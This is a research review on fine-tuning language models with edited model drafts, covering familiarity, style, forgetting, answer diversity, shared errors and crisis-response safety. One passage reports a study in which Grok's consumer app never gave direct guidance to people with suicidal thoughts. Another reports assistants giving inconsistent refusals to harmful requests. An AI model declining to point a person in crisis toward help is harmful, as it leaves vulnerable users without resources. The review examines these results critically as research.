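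If a model gives the four tokens in the answer "Time is a river" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.144, the fourth root of that is 0.616, and the perplexity is 1/0.616, or 1.6. If the last word is "sandwich" instead, with a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity is 12.9. An odd phrasing of an ordinary idea would also raise the perplexity, so we can't tell from perplexity whether the style or the content is unfamiliar.

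Each training step raises the score of the demonstrator's token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This factor is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for one with probability 0.01. Training on answers that are already likely under the model should therefore change it less and preserve more of its existing abilities.

Small changes can still add up if they all go in the same direction. In the metaphor experiments by Fortier and colleagues, a single demonstration was enough to make the model use its most frequent image much more often. So training a model on familiar answers might change it little overall but still make its most frequent choices more dominant.

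### Training on minimally edited drafts

Ren, Wu and Liu (2024), in *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, ran an experiment close to model-seeded editing. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B, both already assistants, on up to 1,000 examples from each of five datasets. The datasets were GSM8K, algebra problems from the competition set MATH, two sets of programming problems, and ECQA, which has multiple-choice common-sense questions with written explanations.

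In the "minimum change" condition, the model to be trained wrote a draft. Correct drafts went into the dataset unchanged, and GPT-4 corrected the others, with instructions to change as little as possible. In one problem, a man writes three-page letters to two friends twice a week. The draft miscounted the letters and got 312 pages a year. GPT-4 corrected the total to 624 and kept the cheerful offer of help at the start.

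| Answers used to train Mistral | GSM8K accuracy | Perplexity of GSM8K answers | Algebra accuracy | Perplexity of algebra answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fine-tuning) | 41.3% | – | 18.5% | – |
| Human-written | 43.4% | 4.5 | 20.6% | 5.8 |
| GPT-4's own | 59.7% | 2.3 | 30.2% | 2.2 |
| Mistral's drafts, minimally edited | 56.2% | 1.7 | 31.4% | 1.9 |

Training on the human-written answers barely improved the model. Training on the edited drafts worked about as well as training on GPT-4's own answers, even though a much weaker model wrote most of the text in the edited drafts. For both models and all five datasets, training on edited drafts gave accuracy at least as high as training on human answers.

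Edited drafts from another model also worked. After training on edited Llama drafts, Mistral reached 54.7% on GSM8K and 29.7% on algebra, slightly less than with its own edited drafts. A company could therefore probably use drafts from several models to counter narrowing and keep most of the benefit.

These figures may not apply directly to human editors. GPT-4 did the editing and was told to preserve the wording, whereas Beemo's human editors changed about 70% of each draft. Many drafts also entered the training data unedited, perhaps around 40% for GSM8K if Mistral did as well on the training problems as on the test. GPT-4 failed to fix some errors in the rest. The human solutions were terse, averaging 129 tokens on GSM8K against 177 for the edited drafts, and people paid to write demonstrations would presumably explain more.

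Both models are also small and old by now. Ren and colleagues measured the trained models' accuracy but not the variety of their answers, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the answers became less varied as accuracy improved.

### How much of the gain is familiarity

Longer explanations account for some of the improvement. When GPT-4 expanded the human GSM8K solutions step by step, keeping the original wording where it could, training on them raised Mistral's accuracy from 43.4% to 50.6%. GPT-4's own answers still trained a better model, though they were much shorter (180 tokens against 315) and had similar perplexity (2.3 against 2.6), so neither length nor perplexity explains the whole difference.

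Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 answer each question and then paraphrase its own answer, so that familiarity varied while the meaning stayed the same. They measured the perplexity of both versions under the model to be trained, then put the more familiar, lower-perplexity version in one dataset and the other version in a second. For Mistral on GSM8K, average perplexity was 2.2 in the more familiar dataset and 5.6 in the less familiar one. Accuracy was 60.0% after training on the first and 54.7% after training on the second. On algebra, the accuracies were 30.3% and 23.1%. They repeated the test with Claude 3.5 as the writer, with Llama as the trained model, and on the ECQA dataset. Training on the more familiar version gave higher accuracy in all twelve comparisons, though in one case by only 0.1 percentage points.

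This is the best evidence that familiarity itself helps. It isn't conclusive, because a second attempt at wording a math solution may be clumsier as well as less familiar.

A much larger study, *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025), supports the same conclusion. It trained 1,070 models from twelve base models and ten datasets. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to produce larger gains, and perplexity predicted the gains better than topic similarity between the training and test data did. The datasets also differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't show that lower perplexity caused the gains.

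Perplexity is also an imperfect guide to which answers make better training data. In *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Ren, Chen and Liu (2025) found that Mistral scored 62.7% on GSM8K after training on step-by-step answers with a perplexity of 2.09, but 59.2% after training on Claude's direct answers, which had a perplexity of 1.96. Step-by-step and repetitive prose is easy to predict even if the model would rarely write that way itself. They proposed a different measure, which shows the model one of its own answers to another question before computing the perplexity. Choosing among ways of generating answers with this measure gave an average accuracy of 64.2%, compared with 63.0% for the average method. When strong models write all the answers, differences in familiarity seem to matter much less than they did between human and model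 answers.

Familiarity can't make up for bad reasoning either. In the 2024 experiments, Mistral scored 68.0% on ECQA after training on human explanations, but only 58.6% after training on those of its own answers that had the correct final choice. Many of those answers used unsound reasoning, which an automatic check of the final choice misses but a careful human editor might notice.

### What consistent style contributes

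In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) tried to separate style from content. They took questions from the programming forum Stack Exchange and from LIMA, and prepared three sets of answers: the human originals, a model's rewordings of them, and the model's own answers. Rewording makes the form more uniform but is meant to keep the content. A model's own answers also tend to have more predictable content. The final sets had 944 programming questions and 407 general ones.

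When GPT-3.5 reworded the human-written programming answers, the standard deviation of their type-token ratio fell from 24.2 to 8.2, close to the 8.1 for GPT-3.5's own answers. The researchers then trained CodeLlama 7B on the programming answers and Llama 3 8B on the general ones.

| Training answers | Programs correct on one attempt | At least one correct in ten attempts | General questions, wins against GPT-4 |
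|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 26.6% | 41.6% | 1.9% |
| Human-written, reworded by GPT-3.5 | 29.8% | 46.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5's own | 31.0% | 47.1% | 5.7% |

The ten-attempt results suggest that uniform answers did not leave the model with too few approaches. If they had, its lead over the model trained on human answers should have shrunk with repeated attempts, but it grew slightly. The win rates are weaker evidence because they are all very low and the judge was another language model, which may prefer prose like its own.

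Consistent answers did not train a better model when their quality was low. A GPT-4 rater gave programming answers written by the much weaker Llama 2 13B a correctness score of 1.7, compared with 3.7 for human answers. The model trained on the Llama answers did no better than the one trained on human answers.

Li, Hua and colleagues also trained a ranking model to pick out consistent, good answers from existing datasets. A version of OLMo 7B trained on the 5,000 highest-ranked examples won 5.6% of comparisons with GPT-4, while the official version, trained on about 320,000 examples, won 3.9%. Picking the examples with the lowest perplexity generally worked less well than using the ranking model, which suggests that consistency helps for reasons other than familiarity. But the ranking model also selected for quality, so its advantage doesn't come from consistency alone.

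If the benefit comes from consistent style, a company could get that consistency without model drafts by asking writers to follow a strict style guide. That may be hard in practice, because LIMA's answers still varied more than the model's even after experts had curated them for a consistent style.

Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, also suspected that inconsistent style had held their model back. They trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, on detailed solutions to 50 hard problems written by former math competitors. The trained model solved 5.5% of a set of competition problems on a single attempt. When they instead trained the base model on solutions to the same 50 problems by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model trained to reason at length, it solved 19.3%. It solved 21.2% even when trained on QwQ solutions with wrong final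 answers. QwQ's solutions also contain a lot of exploring and checking, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of style alone.

Editing by a model made the human solutions more useful for training. The volunteers revised their solutions three times, and training on the last version gave 4.5% accuracy on a single attempt. When another Qwen model edited that version, accuracy rose to 7.8% or 10.0%, depending on the instructions. Du and colleagues believe the editing helped by making the structure more consistent.

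However, accuracy on single attempts may understate the value of the human solutions. The model trained on the volunteers' first version rose from 5.5% accuracy on single attempts to 15.2% with a majority vote over 64 attempts. That put it slightly ahead of a model trained on about 2,500 solutions from an ordinary, non-reasoning model, which rose only from 12.3% to 14.8%. The human solutions may have left more variety in the model's attempts, though the two datasets also differ greatly in size.

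### Forgetting

Fine-tuning on one task can damage a model's performance on others, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Ren and colleagues found that Mistral solved 41.3% of GSM8K before fine-tuning, 26.4% after training on human solutions to algebra problems, and 53.6% after training on its own minimally edited algebra drafts. When they trained it on ECQA instead, its GSM8K score fell to 25.8% with human explanations and rose to 43.3% with edited drafts. The human ECQA explanations had a perplexity of 51, the highest in the study.

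Those explanations were also short, averaging 74 tokens. A model that learns to give brief explanations may stop working through math problems, which would look like forgetting even if it could still solve them when prompted differently.

Work on self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own output or from an earlier version of itself, explains more fully why familiar text might prevent forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives a prompt, a demonstration and an instruction to answer in its own way, while the student receives only the prompt. The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for each token toward the teacher's.

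They tested the idea on tasks that require choosing the right software tool. Qwen2.5-7B solved 42% of them unaided and 100% when shown the demonstrations, so the teacher had the information it needed. The teacher's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 nats for a model trained on the demonstrations by SFT. In a further experiment, a model that learned three skills in turn by self-distillation kept the earlier ones, whereas one trained by SFT got worse at each skill once it started on the next.

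A simpler method is to rewrite the training answers in the model's own style before training it further on them. *RAFT* (2026) does this as its first step, on the theory that answers very unlike the model's own writing cause abrupt changes that overwrite what it knows.

Edited drafts have only some of these advantages. They are fixed before training starts, while self-distillation keeps drawing new answers from the model as it changes. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, on programming problems, SFT on a fixed set of the model's own successful answers gave lower accuracy and more forgetting than a method that kept generating new ones. Familiar text is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting, and an edited draft is less familiar to the model than an answer it wrote alone.

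A model that forgets less might also keep more variety in its outputs. *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) describes an earlier study in which LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, caused less forgetting and preserved more output diversity than full fine-tuning. If training on edited drafts has a similar effect, it could preserve some variety while narrowing the model in other ways. The experiments on edited drafts described above didn't measure this.

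### When more varied answers help

*From Macro to Micro* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against uniform data. The researchers collected 117,000 prompts and had one large model write new answers to all of them. From these, they selected datasets of equal size whose answers contained more or fewer distinct tokens, counting only tokens of medium frequency, which carry most of the meaning. They trained Llama 2 7B on each dataset. A model judge then compared each resulting model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, where a score of 50 meant a tie.

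Going from the least to the most varied answers raised the score by about 5 points with 10,000 examples, 7 with 20,000 and 10 with 30,000. The researchers saw the same pattern when they held the answers to about 500 tokens, and also in two other Llama models.

The benefit depended heavily on what they varied. Choosing answers from more clusters of meaning added less than one point. Selecting by distinct words instead of tokens showed no clear benefit, which is odd if a richer vocabulary helped. Across all the datasets of 10,000 examples, scores tended to be lower when the average embedding distance between answers was greater (a correlation of −0.44).

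These results don't necessarily conflict with the case for consistent style. One model wrote every answer in the main experiments, so the style was probably quite uniform. The variety was in the vocabulary of answers to different prompts, and may largely reflect how many subjects the data covered. This suggests that buyers of training data should want a wide range of content in a consistent style. The results don't show whether they should collect different opinions on the same question.

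Translation would be a good field for comparing the two kinds of data directly, since many translators already edit machine drafts. In *Beyond Human-Only* (2024), translations that started from the same draft remained similar after editing, which fits Toral's finding that post-edited text has a slightly poorer vocabulary. But the comparison covers only the translations themselves and doesn't show which kind would train a better translation system.

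### Varied answers in a familiar style

If the benefit comes mostly from wording, a company could have people write varied answers from scratch and then have a model reword them. Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested this on math and programming in *Shape of Thought*. They had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model paraphrase human solutions without adding details, then trained smaller models on the result. In a similar condition, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 restate the human solution while keeping its logic.

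| Trained model and task | Rewriter | Human-written | Human-written, then reworded | Rewriter's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | GPT-4 | 43.4% | 47.1% | 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | Claude 3.5 | 43.4% | 61.4% | 58.6% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | GPT-4 | 20.6% | 31.0% | 30.2% |
| Mistral 7B, algebra | Claude 3.5 | 20.6% | 24.2% | 27.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | GPT-4 | 36.4% | 39.4% | 42.8% |
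| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | Claude 3.5 | 36.4% | 36.1% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | Gemma 2 27B | 17% | 20% | 23% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | Gemma 2 27B | 30% | 37% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | Gemma 2 27B | 40% | 45% | 49% |

Rewording helped in eight of the nine cases, and in three of them the reworded solutions worked better than the rewriter's own. The benefit varies a lot, and some of it may be noise. For example, the programming test had only 200 problems, so a 5-point gain means ten more solved.

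Greater familiarity, measured as lower perplexity, can't explain all of this. The Gemma paraphrases of the MATH solutions lowered perplexity only from 4.00 to 3.87. GPT-4's rewordings of the GSM8K solutions had slightly higher perplexity under Mistral than the originals, at 4.8 against 4.5, and still trained a better model. More consistent style or clearer explanations may have mattered more.

*SCAR* compared training on human answers, the same answers reworded by GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5's own answers. Rewording achieved about 73% of the improvement from human answers to GPT-3.5's own on programming, but only 46% on general questions. Some of the benefit on general questions may therefore depend on the content also becoming more predictable, which a company would be trying to avoid. It could also reflect the model judge's preferences.

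Rewording can change content by accident. When Mistral reworded the human algebra solutions in its own style, only 24% of its versions still had a correct final answer. Li, Hua and colleagues removed rewordings that had become much more or less predictable than the originals, and kept 407 of LIMA's 1,000 examples. Checking the final answer can catch errors in reworded math solutions, but no comparable check would catch a rewording that toned down an unusual piece of advice.

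But the person who wrote the advice could check it. This reverses the usual order of editing, since the annotator decides what to recommend before the model words it, and then confirms that the point is still there. The answers to the quarrelling friends could then recommend all four remedies in the same clear style. This method would take longer than correcting a finished draft, and it wouldn't help with fiction, where readers want the wording to vary too.

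## Factual and safety-critical questions

An assistant should give the same answer each time someone asks how much ibuprofen they can safely take in a day. If someone writes that they are having suicidal thoughts, every reply should help them reach another person. For questions like these, uniform demonstrations are probably an advantage as long as the shared answer is right. But editors miss many errors in drafts, and an answer that suits most people can be wrong for an unusual case.

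### Where sameness is wanted

In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) argue that similar answers are a problem for some tasks but desirable for others. They sort prompts into eight categories and define what counts as a meaningful difference between two answers in each.

| Category | Example | Meaningful difference | Can one check the answer? |
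|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | What is the largest Spanish-speaking country? | None | Yes |
| Several correct answers | Name one Spanish-speaking country. | Another correct answer | Yes |
| Random choice | Roll a make-believe six-sided die. | Another option | Yes |
| Problem with one solution | How many divisors does 196 have? | Another method | Yes |
| Open-ended problem or design | Design a room for comfort and low energy use. | Another solution or strategy | Partly |
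| Encyclopedic question | Why is Isaac Newton famous? | Another factual perspective | Partly |
| Creative writing | Tell me a riddle. | Other creative elements, such as tone or genre | No |
| Advice or opinion | What is a good Mother's Day gift? | Another view | No |

Identical answers are desirable only when a question has one correct answer. The final result of a math problem should stay the same, but the method can vary. Answers about Newton can emphasize different achievements if credible references support them.

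Ignoring these distinctions can produce errors. Jain and colleagues sampled five responses to each of about 50 short factual questions, most of them from a test called SimpleQA. When they raised the temperature or simply asked for different responses, the models gave about two different answers per question, at most one of which could be right. When they explained in the prompt that there was only one correct answer, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini kept to a single answer. But SimpleQA's developers chose questions that are hard for such models, and GPT-4o gets fewer than 40% of them right, so its consistent answers were probably wrong more than half the time.

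To see whether the categories match what people notice, the researchers had 22 people label 105 pairs of GPT-4o responses as "same" or "different". Half received only a general definition of a meaningful difference, and the other half saw the criterion for the relevant category. The two groups' majority votes had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement, so people seem to apply something like these criteria without instruction.

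Three language models also judged the pairs by the category criteria, and their judgments correlated at 0.90 to 0.94 with the majority vote of the people who had only the general definition. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 and a measure of vocabulary at 0.63. (The paper's introduction gives slightly different averages of 0.93, 0.81 and 0.67.) These last two measures did worst on questions with one correct answer, at 0.43 and 0.25, because two answers can give the same fact in different words. The losses of embedding diversity that Karouzos and colleagues measured on factual tasks may therefore overstate what users lose.

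The study is small, with 15 pairs per category. It includes no math problems because the participants lacked the training to judge them. It also favors the taxonomy somewhat, because two of the three methods for producing the pairs used instructions for GPT-4o to vary exactly what the taxonomy treats as meaningful. For creative writing, the three judges scored 0.67, 0.74 and 0.87, no clear improvement on the 0.79 for embeddings.

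The taxonomy's lack of a safety category matters more here. A person in crisis who asks for help is seeking advice, and the table's recommendation for advice is to give different views. That is reasonable for Mother's Day gifts, but a suicidal person shouldn't get a different view of whether to seek help each time they ask.

### The same answer with different explanations

For a healthy adult who buys ibuprofen without a prescription, the usual limit is 1,200 mg a day. An assistant should give that figure every time, but the rest of the answer can vary. One person only wants to know how many tablets that is, while another wants to know why there is a limit. The assistant should tell someone with kidney disease to ask a doctor before taking any. If a thousand edited demonstrations all give that figure, the uniformity does no harm. But if they also share a two-sentence explanation that never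 mentions kidneys, the model may learn to leave out the warning that matters most to some users.

Mathematics has a clearer example of models repeating the same correct answer. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* reports that leading models, asked ten times to prove that there are infinitely many primes, gave Euclid's proof every time, although at least 200 proofs are known. A student who can't follow Euclid's proof needs a different one, even if one proof is enough for someone who only wants to be convinced.

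The student can ask for a different explanation. When Jain and colleagues told models to solve each math problem by several different methods, they got two or three distinct methods in five solutions. So a model that always offers the same explanation may still be able to give others. The narrowing mainly affects people who don't know there are other explanations to ask for.

In a crisis, a chatbot should take the same actions whoever is asking. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* tests a rubric clinicians use to judge whether a chatbot notices the risk, confirms it by asking, and guides the person to human care. The details should depend on the person. For example, OpenAI works with ThroughLine so that ChatGPT can show helplines for the user's location.

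### How consistent assistants are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures between 0 and 1, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label. Most of these requests had only a few answers with a different label, and only 7% to 12% of all requests had fewer than 16 of their 20 answers share a label. Some of the variation is labeling noise, since two judge models agreed on only 89% of the answers they both labeled.

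Consistency depended heavily on the subject. For requests about self-harm, an average of 99% of the answers had the same label, compared with 57% for requests for copyrighted text. The self-harm figure comes from only 15 requests, and Larsen assigned the subjects by keyword. He suggests that safety training probably gives models clear guidance on self-harm, whereas it is less obvious whether reproducing a copyrighted passage counts as harm. If he is right, uniform demonstrations should help most where annotators would otherwise disagree about what counts as harm. A clear written policy might do the same without model drafts.

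Refusing a harmful request is a different task from helping someone in danger. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested five assistants on both in March 2026 for *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*. Two of their prompts are nearly rewordings of each other. In one, a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice, and in the other, a person asks what to recommend to someone having suicidal thoughts. The researchers sent each prompt 100 times through the consumer app and 100 times through the developers' programming interface. They counted a reply as direct if it gave specific guidance, such as how to reach a crisis line.

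Through the programming interface, all five assistants replied directly to each version at least 97 times out of 100. In the apps, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama did so 90 to 100 times. Claude's app replied directly in all 200 attempts, and Grok's never did. Both apps would get a perfect score on a measure of consistency alone, even though Grok's declined to answer the question. Cantor and colleagues point out that a refusal can do harm if it leaves the person without resources, though a reply they classed as indirect could still contain a link to support.

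Grok's model did reply directly through the API, so the refusals probably came from rules or instructions in the app rather than from its training demonstrations. The test covered only single messages, and the labels don't show whether the advice was good or the phone number was correct.

None of these tests compared uniform demonstrations with varied ones. An older experiment comes closer, though it tested facts, not safety. Fierro, Li and Søgaard (2024), in *Does Instruction Tuning Make LLMs More Consistent?*, compared the base model LLaMA-7B with ten versions fine-tuned on different public datasets. On a multiple-choice test, rewording the instructions changed accuracy by 1.6 percentage points for the base model and by 0.2 to 1.1 for the fine-tuned models. They also tested different wordings of the same fact, such as "X was born in Y" and "X is originally from Y". The base model's predictions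 agreed across wordings 81.9% of the time, compared with 80.5% to 84.8% for the fine-tuned models.

OpenAI models wrote the answers in five of the datasets, and people wrote them in two, Dolly and OpenAssistant. Models trained on the OpenAI-written answers averaged 84.3% agreement and 72.3% accuracy, compared with 81.8% and 71.6% for those trained on the human-written ones. This fits the idea that model-written demonstrations make a model more consistent without making it much more accurate. But the comparison covers only five models and two, and the datasets also differ in size and subject.

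### Reliable advice or a template

Training on uniform demonstrations might also teach a model to give a template reply that fits the typical case, even when the case isn't typical. Several studies of crisis support describe failures of this kind. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations. Only 1.5% of their ratings for noticing risk cited a potentially harmful failure to flag it, but 53% of their ratings for confirming risk cited a potentially harmful failure to ask whether the person was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

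Chatbots also handle ambiguous cases worse than obvious ones. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* reviews four studies that compared chatbots with clinical benchmarks. The chatbots agreed adequately with the benchmarks when the risk was very low or very high, but failed systematically in between. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports similar results from the company Mpathic, whose benchmarks use role plays written by clinicians. The models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, and they missed subtle signs of eating disorders, which people may describe as dieting, discipline or fitness.

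Phone numbers are the simplest example. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* reports that most of the chatbots tested gave American emergency numbers. Even after the researchers supplied a location, only slightly more than half gave the right one. A reply with an American number can follow the template and still be useless to a user in Poland. Cautious replies can also become formulaic. Another review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, cites a study in which only 4% of replies to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content.

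These studies don't show whether uniform demonstrations are to blame. Ambiguous cases are harder for anyone, and a model that had seen no examples of them would fail in the same way. Editing also leaves the prompts in a dataset as varied as before, even though it narrows the answers. If a company collects prompts from people in many countries and circumstances, and its editors adapt each draft to the person asking, the model can learn when to depart from the usual reply. But a good standard draft gives an editor little reason to adapt it. For example, an American phone number in a reply to a Polish user looks correct unless the editor thinks to check it.

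*The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that AI safety research should treat homogenization as a central concern, partly because rare cases can carry the highest stakes. Its experiment covers gender in love stories about a nurse, so it doesn't test that claim. Still, rare, high-stakes cases make an average score a poor measure of safety. If 98% of users need the standard reply, a model can score very well on average while failing the other 2%.

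### Errors that editors miss

Agreement only helps when the shared answer is right, and editors do not reliably ensure that it is. Biro and colleagues tested this in a simulation published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* explains that 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and Medical Economics reports that all but one sent at least one reply with an error in it.

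Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those drafts were too poor for anyone to trust, which may have kept the reviewers alert. The paper adds that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. In the ibuprofen answer, an editor is more likely to notice a wrong figure than a missing warning about kidneys. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revise details such as names and medication dosages.

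How a company sets up the task also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels that an AI had extracted from tables of emissions data. When they had to supply the right value for every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Editors of model drafts always have a similar requirement, since they can't reject a claim without writing something better. Participants in the study who viewed AI less favorably were more accurate, because they missed fewer errors.

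People who write from scratch make mistakes too, but their mistakes are less likely to match, so edited model drafts can do more damage even when the error rate is the same. Suppose 20 demonstrations mention the daily limit for ibuprofen without a prescription, and the drafting model always gives 2,400 mg, a dose that doctors do sometimes prescribe. If editors correct 30% of the drafts, roughly the rate in the physicians' simulation, 14 demonstrations will still have 2,400 mg and 6 will have the correct limit, 1,200 mg. A model that learns these proportions will usually give the wrong limit, perhaps confidently. If 20 people write from scratch instead and 14 get the limit wrong, but their errors are spread evenly over five figures, no wrong figure appears more than three times and the correct one is still the most common.

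In practice the rates would differ. A strong current model may well know the limit better than the average annotator, so its drafts would reduce the number of errors but make the remaining ones more alike. Whether this is better overall depends on how often the drafting model makes the same error every time. A company can estimate this by having experts check a sample of its drafts without time pressure.

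### Whether different models share errors

Different models often make the same mistakes, which limits how much using several drafting models would break up the repeated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two public leaderboards of multiple-choice results. On one, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

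After adjusting for factors such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs. Overall, agreement on wrong answers was nearly 30 points above chance on both leaderboards, so most of the shared error seems to come from something models have in common across companies, such as similar pretraining text or questions with a tempting wrong option. A company's own demonstrations can't explain much of it, though demonstrations might still contribute if many companies train on answers from the same few assistants.

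Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, question how much of this agreement is excessive. (Garg worked on both studies.) Suppose two models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 9%. But if each model gets 95% right on an easy half of the questions and 45% right on a hard half, both will be wrong on about 15% overall, even if the models have nothing in common.

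To allow for this, they estimated the chance that model *j* is right on item *i* as

P = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how much ability matters for it, and Φ converts the sum into a probability. They treated each answer option as a separate item, so a wrong option that tempts every model counts as difficult. With this allowance, the excess agreement on both leaderboards shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

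Their second experiment shows why that doesn't settle the matter. When they included only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement nearly disappeared, and it grew as they added models from other companies. If all the models in a sample are alike, any question they all get wrong looks hard. Adjusting for difficulty can therefore hide the similarity it is supposed to measure. Jo and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right.

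The dispute over why models share errors makes little difference to someone hoping a second assistant will catch the first one's mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a legal question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. Giving weaker models a vote may explain part of the shortfall, but voting among one model's own samples also lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA.

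Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that the paper cites as typical for human forecasters. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

A company that edits drafts from several strong models will probably remove each model's quirks but not the misconceptions the models share. An editor who looks up the answer before reading the draft would help with both problems.

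### Which facts an assistant mentions

A model can also make no factual errors but lose variety by repeating the best-known facts. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this for 27 models on 155 topics. For each topic they used 200 differently worded prompts, split the responses into individual claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims. They also adjusted for how much of what the model could produce was covered by each sample.

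In most model families, newer versions made more varied claims than older ones. Developers probably trained on more model-written text over those three years, so such text doesn't inevitably narrow the range of facts a model gives. But every model's claims were still less varied than those in the top 40 pages of a Google search, even though the method understated the variety of the search results. Giving the models search results made their claims more varied. On topics specific to one country, the models' own knowledge reflected English-language Wikipedia more than the local-language version.

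Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Since the method also counts false claims, invented facts may explain part of the difference.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* reports a worse result, but it repeats a single prompt. It asked models 100 times for a text about a famous physicist, and they named only about 6% of the physicists on the corresponding Wikipedia page, most often Einstein. The two results are compatible because varied questions bring out facts that a model rarely offers by default. The people most affected are therefore those who all ask the same general question.

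The loss could grow if each model writes the drafts for the next. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, simulated such a loop with very small models of about 125 million parameters. They trained either one model on all the data or several models on separate parts of it, then pooled the generated text and retrained the models on it, for ten rounds. A single model predicted real Wikipedia text best at the start but deteriorated quickly, and a group of four did best on average over the ten rounds. Replacing 10% of the generated text with original text in each round also helped, though less than using more models.

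Nobody edited the text in that experiment. An editor who corrects a date or mentions a lesser-known physicist adds information the model didn't supply, so edited drafts should lose facts more slowly than the simulation suggests. The size of the difference depends on whether editors add facts or only remove mistakes.

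## Calibration and the detection of uncertain answers

When an editor misses an error in a draft, a user is more likely to catch it if the assistant shows some doubt. Training on demonstrations that all agree could remove that doubt, which would be a loss if the doubt was a good guide to which answers were wrong and an improvement if it wasn't.

### How to measure a model's doubt

Suppose someone asks an assistant when a bridge opened. Before the model writes "1931", it gives that token a probability, and a developer who can see the probability can treat it as a measure of confidence. The developer can also use the answer's average token entropy, which is high when several tokens were about equally likely.

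An assistant can also state its confidence in words, such as "probably 1931" or "I'm 80% sure". Any user can read these phrases, but SFT teaches them the same way it teaches any other text, so a model can learn to write "probably" even when it gives 1931 a probability close to 1.

Finally, a developer can ask the model the same question ten times. If seven answers give 1931 and three give 1932, the model is presumably unsure, even if every answer sounds confident. Narrowing threatens this signal most directly, because the signal depends on the answers differing.

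A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/N) |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

where nₘ is the number of answers in bin m and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with an average confidence of 95%, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers with an average confidence of 65%, of which 26 (65%) are right. The gaps are 15 points and zero, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

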